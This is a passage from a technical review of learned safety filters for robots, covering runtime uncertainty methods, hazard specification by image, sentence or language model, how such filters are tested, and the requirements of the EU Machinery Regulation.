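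Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, which had to pull a block from the tower and place it on top. They trained the world model on 720 recordings, only 90 of which showed the tower collapsing. They then replayed the arm movements from 50 runs that had ended in a collapse. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the plain latent filter, even though they gave the plain filter a higher intervention threshold to help it. The blocks always started in the same arrangement, and the replays don't show whether the arm would have finished the game.

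If even the fallback action's u is above ε, UNISafe can stop the robot and ask for help. In the Jenga game, it kept working when the target block changed to a colour the world model could handle, and halted when the scene looked very different from the recordings.

### Why an ensemble can agree and be wrong

All the networks in an ensemble learn from the same recordings. If those recordings come from dry floors, the networks will agree that the robot will brake normally, even on a slippery floor. Low disagreement means that the training data support one answer, which may no longer be true.

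Cao and Bansal demonstrate this with a simulated car. They trained its world model on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone where the car travels 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside. In the run they present, it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in a situation that their method correctly classifies as familiar.

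*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found a further problem with long predictions in the type of world model that UNISafe uses. It compared the model's 50-step predictions with the simulator's results for the same actions on four simulated balancing and walking tasks. The gap between predicted and true body positions kept growing. When the starting state was unfamiliar, the networks' disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen from familiar starts. This happened because the predictions had drifted towards states that were common in training, where the networks agree.

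By contrast, when a comparison model worked from joint positions instead of images, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement rose, so the ensemble gave a useful warning. Berger and colleagues describe the drift as an observation, not an established mechanism, but they don't expect better uncertainty estimates alone to fix it.

UNISafe has some protection against this drift because V records the lowest margin along the way, so a single step with high disagreement marks a future as unsafe. However, if the disagreement at the first unfamiliar step stays just below ε, later steps may look more and more familiar.

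### Adjusting the threshold from the value function's own errors

Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, leaves V as it is and changes the intervention threshold while the robot runs. After each action, the filter encodes the new camera image as z′ and computes the value that training would have aimed for:

R = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), V(z′) }

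If the critic's earlier estimate Q(z, a) was higher than R, it was too optimistic, and the filter stores the difference as a score. From the stored scores it calculates an allowance q for optimism. It lets the next proposed action through only if its Q is at least

q + γδ + (1 − γ) ℓ(z)

Frequent large errors therefore raise the threshold, and accurate estimates lower it again.

Ordinary conformal prediction would fix q in advance and assume that new data resemble the old. Adaptive conformal inference drops that assumption and corrects itself after every step. It keeps a running level α_t, sets q so that a share α_t of past scores exceeds it, and then updates the level:

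α_t+1 = α_t + λ(α − miss)

Here α is the target rate of misses, λ controls the speed of adaptation, and "miss" is 1 if the latest score exceeded q and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the settings in the paper's car test, each miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. Five misses in a row take α_t from 0.2 to zero, where q becomes infinite and the fallback takes over. α_t holds steady only if there is one miss for every four successes, which is the 20% target.

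In the car test, the car drove past two obstacles while its speed and steering varied at random. A filter with a fixed threshold allowed between 3.4 and 4.8 violations per run of about 600 steps, while ACoFi allowed between 1.7 and 2.4. In a harder simulated driving task with 1,000 steps, violations fell from 140 with the fixed threshold to 20 with ACoFi's strictest setting. The car reached an average of 0.8 goals with that setting, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 5.9 with no filter.

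These violations are steps on which the learned V falls below a limit, not collisions. The same V controls the filter. If V did not account for an obstacle, the paper would count no violations even if the car hit it.

The score has the same weakness, because Q and R both depend on the learned V. If V is wrong in the same way before and after an action, Q and R match and the score is zero. This happened in the slippery zone in Cao and Bansal's experiment. For several steps after the car sped up, V rated each new state at least as safe as Q had predicted, so the threshold didn't adapt in time and the car collided.

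### Comparing predictions with what the cameras show

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the world model's error directly. In each cycle, it compares the latent state ẑ that the model predicted with the latent state z that the encoder infers from the new image:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent errors into a radius. The filter predicts the next latent state under the proposed action, finds the lowest V among states within that radius of the prediction, and switches to the fallback if that value is at or below δ.

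Suppose the predicted next state has a value of 0.5, δ is 0.15, and V falls by at most 0.3 for each unit of distance in the latent space. With a radius of 1, the lowest value is 0.2 and the action passes. If the world model's predictions get worse and the radius grows to 1.5, the lowest value is 0.05 and the filter intervenes, even though V hasn't changed.

A very large radius would include latent states that correspond to nothing in the real world, so Cao and Bansal cap the radius at a level calibrated on held-out recordings. Each run starts with the radius at the cap because the filter has no errors to learn from yet.

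In the slippery zone, e rose as soon as the car sped up. The radius grew, and the fallback steered the car clear of the obstacle. This is a single illustrated run, chosen to show how the signals differ, so it does not show how often each filter would fail.

In the tomato test, Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws from a dustpan under each of three conditions with four filters, for a total of 480 runs. Under familiar conditions, every filter prevented a substantial number of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the plain latent filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. UNISafe did well because the jerk was an unfamiliar action, which ensemble disagreement detects. The new filter clearly outperformed UNISafe only with old camera images. These images look normal, so they would cause little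 disagreement in the ensemble, but they didn't match the predictions.

The comparison also depends on what the encoder records. If it omits a block's position, as in the maze test by Mootz and colleagues, the predicted and inferred states can match perfectly even when the block is not where it is expected to be. ACoFi and UNISafe also work from the latent state, so neither would detect the error.

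### Why an observed error can come too late

ACoFi and the filter from Cao and Bansal can measure an error only after the robot has acted. Suppose the braking robot from the earlier examples coasts towards the wall at 4 m/s on the slippery floor that halves its braking power. Its motion matches the predictions until the filter brakes, 4.2 metres from the wall, so both error signals stay at zero until then. The error becomes measurable a tenth of a second later, when the robot is moving at 3.9 m/s instead of the predicted 3.8 m/s. By then it needs more than 7.6 metres to stop but is only 3.8 metres from the wall.

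Cao and Bansal's slippery zone was easier to detect in time because it changed the car's speed immediately, while there was still room to turn. Starting with the largest radius helps at the beginning of a run, but not if the floor changes after a long stretch of accurate predictions.

Like disagreement, the measures that Hansen and Wang propose can be computed before the robot acts. One of them decodes the predicted latent state into an image, re-encodes it and checks whether the result matches the original prediction. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each measure had a rank correlation with prediction quality of about 0.8 in magnitude. Hansen and Wang tested the measures only in simulation, and not in a safety filter. They also used one measure to choose where to collect more data, which improved the model on new tasks after 50 runs per task. Doing this on a real robot would mean seeking out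 the situations in which the filter is least reliable.

### Preparing V for plausible errors

Some failures give a robot no warning. A fried egg on a spatula may slide onto the plate or flip over, depending on how much oil is underneath, and the robot finds out only when the egg moves. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, therefore include such variation when training V. Like the training methods described earlier, theirs uses an adversary, but this one changes the world model's predictions. On a real robot arm serving an egg from spatulas with different surfaces, this reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

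The adversary must be limited to plausible outcomes. Seo and Bajcsy allow it to choose only outcomes that are sufficiently likely under the world model and that resemble recorded states. They also tried limiting it by plain distance in the latent space, as Cao and Bansal's filter does. With this limit, V labelled 79% of safe states as unsafe on a simulated car whose steering sometimes reversed, compared with 4% for the full method. On a car that drifted sideways, V labelled 25% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 7% for the full method.

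Equal distances in a latent space can therefore correspond to very different physical changes, which is a reason to doubt that a single radius suits every situation. The result doesn't carry over directly to Cao and Bansal's filter, because that filter applies its radius to one step at run time, while Seo and Bajcsy's adversary acts on every step of training. Seo and Bajcsy's method is also limited because the adversary draws on variation in the recordings, so it can't prepare V for a kind of floor or object that the recordings don't contain.

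### What the coverage theorems cover

Each of the three runtime filters has a theorem about how often its signal stays within a limit. The table shows the results of applying these theorems to settings from the tests.

| Filter and test | What the theorem counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| UNISafe, Jenga | Steps with disagreement above ε, in runs like the recorded ones | 10% of steps, in at least 90% of runs |
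| ACoFi, car | Steps on which the learned V turns out lower than the filter's bound | 20% in the long run, 37% over 100 steps |
| Cao and Bansal, tomato | Steps on which the prediction error exceeds the radius | 45% in the long run, 62% over 100 steps, with at least 75% probability |

UNISafe's theorem limits false alarms in situations like those in the recordings. It doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch any unfamiliar situations, because a threshold so high that the filter never raised an alarm would also satisfy the theorem.

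The other two theorems rely on adaptive conformal inference, which makes no assumption about where the data come from. This is an advantage in an open world, but the guarantee is an average over time. With the settings above and α_t starting at 0.2, the share of misses can exceed the 20% target by up to 17/T after T steps. That is 17 percentage points after 100 steps, which take less than seven seconds at 15 decisions per second. The guarantee also doesn't limit when the misses occur, so a robot could predict accurately while it crosses an empty room, predict wrongly whenever it reaches for a vase, and still meet the target.

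ACoFi's limit concerns the learned V, and the paper calls the result a soft safety guarantee and notes that ACoFi doesn't certify the fallback. In Cao and Bansal's theorem, the long-run limit of 45% is the 20% target plus a 25% allowance from calibrating the cap. Even on a step where the true latent state lies within the radius, the robot is safe only if V is accurate for that state. V also relies on the world model's predictions being correct from then on, so the search allows for only one wrong step. Cao and Bansal say that their filter reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety, and that its interventions can make new runs unlike the calibration runs, which would invalidate the theorem.

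### Fewer failures or more finished tasks

In Cao and Bansal's largest simulated test, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. They then made the world model less accurate by changing the length of its time step or feeding it images up to four steps old. Under these conditions, their filter had the most successes and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the plain latent filter, but UNISafe had the fewest failures.

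UNISafe achieved this by often leaving the task unfinished. The ensemble kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar, so the fallback repeatedly took over and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, which they attribute to a task policy that had never learned to continue after an intervention. The hardware replays couldn't reveal this problem because a recorded movement continues regardless of what the filter does.

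Seo and Bajcsy found an extreme case of this trade-off. They simulated a robot arm that tilts one block so that a second block slides off it onto a third. The second block's weight and friction varied between runs. The table shows the results for a task policy trained on successful runs.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| Plain latent filter | 56% | 40% | 4% |
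| Adversary limited to plausible outcomes | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| Adversary also allowed implausible outcomes | 0% | 11% | 89% |

The last filter had the lowest failure rate, but the arm never completed the task. The filter's V had learned to predict that blocks would fall in physically impossible ways, so it rated almost every action unsafe.

Cao and Bansal argue that failures should count more than unfinished tasks, because a robot can retry a stalled task but can't undo breaking a vase. That holds for a globe and a shelf, but not for the pan of wax on the hotplate, which overheats if the arm stalls, or for a humanoid that stops halfway through a step. The right balance therefore depends on whether it is safe for the robot to wait.

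## Hazards that were never specified

A filter can fail to prevent an accident in two ways. It may misjudge whether the robot can still avoid a hazard in the filter's failure set, or the hazard may be missing from that set. A more accurate V helps only with the first problem, because training computes V for whatever failure set the designer supplies.

Suppose the designer's margin function is ℓ, and a missing hazard has a margin g that is negative when the hazard does harm. The correct margin is then min{ℓ, g}. This is never higher than ℓ, so the correct value is never higher than V. Omitting a hazard can only make the robot look safer than it is, and the size of the error can't be determined from V. Held-out test data won't reveal the error either if their labels come from the same failure set.

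Nobody can list every hazard in a home in advance, as Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*. Their examples include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and leaving a blanket on a space heater. None of these is a collision, and the harm may come long after the robot acts. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change the failure set while the robot is running.

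### An image as the constraint

*AnySafe* trains a single latent filter for many possible failure sets. The user supplies an image of the outcome to prevent, such as a table with chocolates in a forbidden area, and the encoder turns it into a latent state z_c. The margin is then

ℓ(z; z_c) = −similarity(p(z), p(z_c))

where p is a small network, called a projector, that keeps only the features relevant to failure. The margin is −1 when the current scene matches the image and rises as the two become less alike. Failure begins at a threshold δ instead of zero. During training, the algorithm picks random images from the world model's recordings, treats each as the failure to avoid, and learns V(z; z_c) for all of them together. A new image therefore requires no retraining.

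Conformal prediction sets δ from pairs of images labelled as similar. In a test with a simulated car, two images counted as similar if the car's positions were within a chosen radius. With the same value function and radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach to the forbidden position averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. The statistical guarantee covers only the recognition of similar images, not the accuracy of the value function.

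Across 50 constraint images, the filter labelled 8% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4% for a filter trained on one fixed obstacle. The two fallback policies avoided failure from 92% and 91% of safe starting states. Without the projector, the filter labelled 48% of unsafe states as safe, because raw similarity between latent states was a poor measure of distance from the obstacle.

On a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 30 recorded sweeps that pushed objects towards a forbidden area. With the adaptable filter, the objects came too close less than 2% of the time. The researchers also compared it with three fixed filters, each trained for one area of the table. When the constraint image showed a spot between two of these areas, only the adaptable filter detected the danger.

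The method works only for images like those in the world model's training data. For the arm, the projector also learned similarity from the objects' positions, so an image can specify where the chocolates must not go but cannot specify that the brush must not crush them.

### A sentence as the constraint

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train a critic that takes in a sentence such as "avoid the milk box", along with camera images and the robot's joint readings. An existing vision-language-action model, π0.5, encodes all three. In two of the three simulated tasks, an arm moves a block or wipes a table without touching the objects named in the sentence. In the third, it stacks coloured blocks in a set order, and the sentence names the next block to grasp.

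The filter reduced collisions with named objects from 76% to 46% of episodes when the arm moved a block, and from 84% to 72% when it wiped the table. But success at moving the block fell from 100% to 40%, and the share of dirt wiped up fell from 62% to 6%. A version that received exact object positions instead of images still collided in 46% of block-moving episodes and 48% of wiping episodes, so poor vision explains only some of the collisions.

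A filter could also reduce collisions by avoiding every object. To check for this, Tabbara and colleagues steered the arm towards the named object in one run and towards an unnamed object in another. A perfect filter would score 0% in the first column of the table and 100% in the second.

| Task and objects | Touched the named object | Touched the unnamed object |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block, familiar objects | 26% | 74% |
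| Moving a block, unseen objects | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping, familiar objects | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping, unseen objects | 56% | 70% |

The sentence clearly affected what the arm touched when the objects were familiar, but in the block-moving task the difference shrank from 48 percentage points to 8 with unseen objects (a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box).

New colours caused less trouble. With three blocks, the arm grasped only correct blocks in 80% of episodes with familiar colours and in 82% after two of the colours changed. The rate fell to 72% when two of the blocks were also cylinders instead of cubes, and to 62% when a cylinder and a cube had the same colour, so that only shape distinguished them. With four blocks, new colours reduced the rate from 64% to 44%. These colours and objects were new to the filter, but π0.5's training data probably included them.

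The sentence also only selects among hazards that the researchers could already measure. During training, they computed the margin from distances in the simulator, and no such formula exists for a spill. A vision-language model could in principle judge whether an image shows the failure described in a sentence. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on 500 images, half of which showed failures. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56% of the failures and correctly classified 95% of the other images. Four models detected fewer than 2% of the failures. The test included models up to GPT-5.5, so newer ones may do better.

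### Rules inferred from the scene

An image or a sentence helps only if the user has already noticed the hazard. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, instead use a language model to propose the rules. Given the names of the objects on a table and of the object in the robot's gripper, the model outputs where the held object must not go, which objects call for extra caution, and whether the gripper may rotate freely. For a cup of water and a laptop, the rules are that the cup must stay out of the space above the laptop, approach the laptop slowly and remain upright.

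The filter represents "above the laptop" as a solid shape that extends up past the arm's reach. A control barrier function keeps the gripper out of this shape, checking 45 times per second. If the robot is holding a dry sponge, the filter leaves the space above the laptop open.

When asked about one object and one relation at a time, the language model, GPT-4o, found 99% of the correct rules on a test set of more than 50 rules, but only 60% of the rules it proposed were correct. When asked for all the rules at once, it found 78% of the correct rules, and only 29% of those it proposed were correct. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the wording of their questions until they were satisfied with the accuracy on validation data, so the results may be worse in other environments.

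In 40 runs with a person steering the arm, the filter prevented every violation of the rules that Brunke and colleagues' system had generated. If the language model had overlooked a hazard, there would have been no rule about it and so no violation to count.

CORE, the system presented in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, infers rules for a mobile robot that has no map. A vision-language model describes safe and unsafe areas in the camera image with four relations: on, near, around and between. For example, the area around a wet-floor sign is unsafe, as is the space between cones in a line. A second network finds the objects in the image, and depth measurements place the areas on a grid with 20-centimetre cells. A control barrier function then keeps the robot in the safe cells.

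The simulated tests took place in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of the 60 runs, the task policy steered the robot toward a place it should not enter. All four filters in the table used the same enforcement method.

| Source of the rules | Unsafe tasks prevented | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| People who know the scene | 97% | 100% |
| CORE, from camera images | 93% | 97% |
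| Language model, before seeing the scene | 17% | 93% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% |

The third row covers general rules that the language model wrote in advance, such as avoiding hazard indicators. These rules worked for prominent warning signs but for little else.

The researchers also ran CORE 30 times on a Spot, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. It prevented 13 of 15 unsafe tasks and allowed 13 of 15 safe ones. One of the four failures occurred because the vision-language model proposed a rule so strict that it blocked a safe route. In the other three, the system misidentified an object or put a boundary in the wrong place. The robot never crossed a correctly placed boundary, so better enforcement would not have prevented any of these failures.

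The scenarios suited the four relations CORE can express. All four describe where the robot may or may not go, so none can express a hazard such as a lamp that will pull on a pitcher when moved.

### The right rule in time to obey it

Tsai and colleagues argue that protection needs what they call validity and viability. Validity means that the robot's constraints match what safety requires in the current situation. Viability means that the robot can still satisfy those constraints. V measures viability for a given failure set, but validity depends on whoever or whatever defines that set.

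A robot can learn the correct constraint too late to satisfy it. Suppose the braking robot from the earlier examples is moving at 4 m/s towards a person standing 5 metres away, with a V of +1 metre. It then detects that the cup it is carrying is full. It can brake at no more than 1 m/s² without a spill, so V drops to −3 metres. Both values were correct for their constraints, but to stop in time without a spill, the robot needed to detect the full cup at least 3 metres earlier.

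How quickly a robot finds rules therefore affects its safety. The vision-language model in CORE takes 4.1 seconds per image. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 4.1 metres in that time and, braking at 2 m/s², needs another 0.25 metres to stop. At 4 m/s, the total is about 20 metres. CORE's guarantee that at least 90% of trips stay safe assumes that the robot detects unsafe areas at a certain rate and before it enters them. Two of the simulated failures happened because the model missed a hazard in one image and detected it in a later one, too late for the robot to respond.

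The lamp whose cord is caught around a pitcher's handle is a test of validity. If the robot can't see where the cord runs, Tsai and colleagues would have it look from another angle or ask the user. If it still can't determine whether the cord is caught, it should act only in ways that are safe either way, or leave the lamp where it is. Hsu and colleagues' theorem requires the same of a monitor with uncertain sensors, but the relevant possibilities are already specified for their monitor, whereas this robot must first identify the cord as relevant.

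Tsai and colleagues propose a test that keeps the request, the lamp and the pitcher the same and changes only the path of the cord. A robot that moves the lamp the same way both times has not accounted for the cord. If it detects the snag and pulls anyway, it has failed either to predict the effect or to enforce the constraint.

### Hazards that depend on history

Some hazards are no longer visible when the robot has to avoid them. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that wipes up spilled paint with a dark cloth, then gets interrupted while rinsing it. Later, someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the camera can't show whether it still contains paint, and the task log may list the cleaning as complete. They argue that before wiping the chair, the robot should check that this particular cloth is clean, wash it again, or use one already known to be clean.

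V can handle this case in principle, because the paint affects what happens next and so belongs in the robot's state, but the robot has to remember the paint. Sinha and colleagues give the similar example of a container whose lid someone loosened earlier, which makes some grips unsafe. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) gives a robot's planner a memory of such conditions, including whether objects are clean or dirty. Tsai and colleagues warn that a memory built for completing tasks may discard a fact once the current task no longer needs it, although the cloth stays dirty when the task changes.

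Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, can express rules such as "the cloth must not touch furniture until it is clean". *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) extends value functions and safety filters to such rules. Tabbara and colleagues describe one approach, which breaks a rule into several value functions and switches between them as the task progresses. Two would be enough for the cloth rule, with contact with furniture in the failure set only until the cloth is clean.

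Even if both value functions are exact, the robot can switch between them at the wrong time. It may treat an attempted rinse as a successful one, or confuse two similar cloths. SafeManip, a set of simulated tests that Tsai and colleagues discuss, includes a rule against touching clean surfaces with a contaminated tool, but it reads the contamination from the simulator. A real robot would need evidence from its own sensors, which for the cloth could mean unfolding it and pressing it against white fabric.

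Tsai and colleagues offer thought experiments and no new data, so they don't show how often such accidents would happen. CORE's trials support one part of their argument, since every failure on the real robot came from the rules or their placement. But those trials involved one robot in one laboratory, and none of the hazards depended on history.

### What filters for known hazards still prevent

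Tsai and colleagues argue that safety matters most at the limits of a robot's abilities, in reply to the objection that more capable robots will recognise these hazards without separate protection. A robot that can't deliver a hot drink may still be able to put it down away from people, which they count as a safe outcome even though the task failed.

Another reply is that a filter can be valuable without covering every hazard. Results from Brunke and colleagues allow a rough check, because they tested a filter that prevented only collisions and violations of the arm's own limits. Across eight combinations of a scene and a held object, it eliminated all violations in three, where they had occupied 11% to 36% of time steps without a filter. In the other five, violations still occupied 31% to 65% of time steps, because the filter had no rules about water, flames or blades and did little to prevent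 those hazards.

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose combining both kinds of protection. One module screens the robot's plans for dangers that depend on meaning, such as handing someone a knife in the wrong circumstances. Another checks every motor command for physical safety. Both are needed because the plan check is too slow to prevent a sudden collision, and the motor check doesn't account for what makes a knife different from a spoon. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) also call for layered safeguards that take context into account, because people can trick AI-controlled robots into unsafe actions.

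The modules have to exchange more than a yes-or-no answer. Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot in the middle of the room, still holding the pan. Kim and colleagues instead propose translating the danger into a distance that the physical filter can enforce, for example 1 metre instead of the usual 0.3. The robot could then slow down, go around the child and put the pan down somewhere else. The first module would reject the plan only if the physical filter reported that it couldn't keep that distance. In Tsai and colleagues' terms, this updates the constraint and checks viability at the same time.

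Adding modules helps less if they make the same mistakes. Two modules that each miss 10% of hazards will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if their errors coincide completely. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that large models often share training data, so a model that checks plans may overlook the same hazards as the model that wrote them. They also warn that a robot may be unable to move if each module applies its strictest standard separately. Like Tsai and colleagues, they argue for a design but do not test it.

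The two positions are compatible. Filters for known hazards are useful even if the list of hazards is incomplete, but Tsai and colleagues' objection still applies to claims that a robot is safe because each module passed its own test. A planner, a monitor and a controller can all work as designed while relying on the same outdated information about the room.

### Treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous

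A robot could avoid hazards without naming them by staying away from anything unfamiliar, as UNISafe does when the predictors in its ensemble disagree. This can work where the robot's surroundings hardly change. In a home, new objects and arrangements appear almost every day, and most are harmless. If one in a hundred unfamiliar situations were dangerous, 99 of every 100 interventions would be unnecessary. Sinha and colleagues note that a robot that asks for help too often can overwhelm its supervisors and defeat the point of having a general-purpose robot.

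The opposite error is more serious, because many hazards look familiar. The robot may have handled hundreds of lamps, cords and pitchers, and the painted cloth looks like any other folded cloth. A world model trained on many recordings of cups passing over laptops would predict that movement accurately, so an ensemble's predictions would be unlikely to disagree. Novelty detection measures how well the robot can predict an outcome, so it can miss a predictable outcome that people would object to.

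Unfamiliar inputs also become harder to define as models grow. Sinha and colleagues ask what "out-of-distribution" could mean for a model trained on data from the whole internet. Engineers often cannot access that data, and ensembles of such large models take too much computing power to run.

Unfamiliarity is therefore a poor substitute for naming hazards, but it can be a good reason to look more closely. Rules proposed by a language model are also better treated as reasons to check, since a robot that obeyed every rule GPT-4o proposed would be needlessly restricted. If the robot could easily check a suspected hazard, by moving its camera to see where a cord runs or by asking whether a cup is full, it could dismiss many false alarms before they interfered with its work. It would have to make these checks while it could still stop safely.

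## Testing a learned filter and the rules it must meet

A fair test counts the failures the filter prevented, the failures it caused, the safe actions it blocked, and the tasks it kept the robot from finishing. If a test counted only failures, a filter that never let the robot move would pass.

### What a fair test counts

A tester needs runs without the filter to count the failures it prevented, but totals alone can hide failures it caused. Suppose a robot fails in 40 of 100 runs without a filter and in 10 of 100 with it. The filter may have prevented 30 failures and caused none, or prevented 35 and caused five. The tester can check by running each starting situation twice, with and without the filter, and looking for pairs in which only the filtered robot failed. A simulator can repeat a situation exactly, but two runs on a real robot always differ a little, so some of these pairs will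 occur by chance.

Averages can also hide cases where a filter does harm. CrossSafe reduced collisions on average across five robots but increased them on one robot. The plain latent filter in the block-pulling test reduced failures with one task policy and increased them with another.

Ideally, testers would measure unnecessary blocking by comparing the learned filter with the perfect filter that Hsu and colleagues define, since any override that the perfect filter would not make is unnecessary. Testers can compute the perfect filter for a simulated car with three state variables, but not for an arm holding a bag of sweets. For the arm, they can count the interventions in runs that would have succeeded without the filter. This measure is rough because the unfiltered robot may have succeeded by luck.

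A higher intervention threshold usually prevents more failures but also blocks more safe actions, so two filters are hard to compare if each runs at the threshold its developers chose. Comparing them at the same rate of blocked actions is fairer. Almost any filter looks good when the task policy is careful, so a test should include a policy that heads for the hazard.

### Replayed failures and closed-loop trials

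A good task policy fails too rarely to test a filter quickly, so researchers often replay recorded failures. The robot repeats the commands from a run that ended badly, and the filter has to intervene. Each replay includes a danger, and all filters are tested on the same ones, so a few dozen replays can distinguish a good filter from a poor one.

But recorded commands don't adapt when the filter changes one of them, so the rest no longer fit the robot's situation. The arm may then move harmlessly through empty air, which counts as a success, whereas a real task policy might have repeated the dangerous movement until the filter missed it. Replays also don't show whether the robot would have finished its task. If testers replay only failures, a filter that blocks everything gets a perfect score, which is why Cao and Bansal replayed as many successful throws as failed ones.

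In a closed-loop trial, the task policy responds to the result of each intervention. Such trials reveal stalling, jerky switching and failures that begin after the filter has handed back control, but they reveal little about a filter that is seldom needed. The careful Skittles policy hardly ever spilled anything even without a filter, so its runs can't show how many spills the filter prevents. The result also applies only to the filter and task policy that were tested together, and it may change when engineers update the policy.

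Hazards that depend on history need a different test design. For the cloth that may still hold paint, Tsai and colleagues propose washable paint, replaceable white fabric and a final scene that always looks the same. The tester varies only whether the robot cleaned and checked the cloth, was interrupted, or merely logged the job as done. The tester then records what the robot does and separately measures the paint on the cloth and fabric. Without the paint measurements, a robot that happened to pick a clean cloth would look as careful as one that had checked.

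### How many runs a rare failure demands

Most real-robot trials of learned filters have tens of runs, and a few have hundreds. The table covers trials of this size in which the filter never failed. Its last column gives the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence, if the runs are independent.

| Test without a failure | Runs | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
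| Quadcopter with a hidden obstacle (Tonkens and colleagues) | 10 | 26% |
| Arm lifting wax off a hotplate, with infrared (Kim and colleagues) | 20 | 14% |
| Arm picking up sweets, each task (Ahmed and Begum) | 50 | 6% |
| Simulated quadruped with a planner that avoids obstacles (Lin and colleagues) | 100 | 3% |

For a robot that works all day, failures per hour are more informative than failures per run. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives

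T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

If 100 one-minute runs produced no failures, the tester would have 1.7 hours of data and could conclude only that failures occur less than about 1.8 times an hour. Showing that they occur less than once per million hours would require three million hours without a failure, which is about 340 years of continuous work for one robot or four months for a thousand robots. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours. Retraining the network restarts the count, unless the developer can show that the change doesn't affect safety.

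Robot safety functions commonly have to meet performance level d of ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. This level sets an upper limit of one failure per million hours.

### Ways to need fewer hours

Ten thousand simulated robots running in parallel at normal speed would complete three million hours in 12.5 days. The result applies to real robots only if failures happen in the simulator as often as in reality and for the same reasons. The humanoid value network mislabelled 0.2% of falling states in simulation but 20% in recordings of a real robot, a gap that more simulated hours would not have reduced.

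Fault injection saves time by creating the danger on purpose. Testers oil the floor, delay the camera images or switch off a sensor, and measure how often the filter then fails. The overall rate is

failures per hour = (encounters with the hazard per hour) × (share of encounters that end in failure)

If a robot meets a slippery patch once per 1,000 hours, the filter can fail in at most one encounter in 1,000 to stay within the limit of one failure per million hours. About 3,000 test runs without a failure would show this, which takes 50 hours at a minute per run. The calculation depends on knowing how often the hazard occurs and on the oiled test floor resembling the slippery floors the robot will meet. The limit also covers all hazards combined, so if there were ten, each as frequent as the slippery patch, each would need about 30,000 runs. The calculation omits failures from hazards that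 nobody thought to test, which add to the real failure rate.

A stated operating domain reduces the number of conditions to test. A warehouse operator can keep the floor dry and limit where people walk, so the manufacturer doesn't need to test the robot on oily floors or around toddlers. This works only if someone enforces the limits or the robot can detect when it is outside them, and conditions are much harder to control in a home.

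Hsu and colleagues warn that an average over the domain can hide a systematic fault. If one visitor in 100,000 uses a wheelchair and the robot never recognises wheelchairs, the average will look excellent. A developer therefore needs to inject faults to test for specific failures, as well as run random trials to estimate the average.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers most robots sold in the EU, but not road vehicles, machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, or household appliances covered by certain electrical and radio rules. The last exclusion may apply to some home robots.

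The regulation defines a safety function as one that eliminates or reduces a risk of injury or damage to health, and whose failure may increase that risk. A learned filter that keeps a robot arm away from people would fit this definition, but one that only keeps sweets in a bag probably would not.

Two entries in the regulation's list of high-risk products concern machine learning. One covers safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machines with such systems built in, but applies only to those systems. For both, the manufacturer can't simply declare that the product complies and must involve a notified body, an independent assessor approved for the purpose, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

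Self-evolving systems that operate with some autonomy must also meet three requirements. The system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must allow safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the data must remain available for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time. The first requirement is hard to apply to a household robot that accepts any spoken instruction, because nobody has defined its task in advance.

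Another provision, which applies to every control system, forbids a machine from changing its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. Among filters that adapt, ACoFi lowers its intervention threshold after a run of accurate predictions, and RefineCBF can enlarge the safe set while the robot operates. A manufacturer would have to show that neither change can create a hazard. A method that only makes the filter more cautious, such as HJ-Patch, should be easier to defend, although stopping the robot can also be hazardous.

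### Whether a frozen network counts

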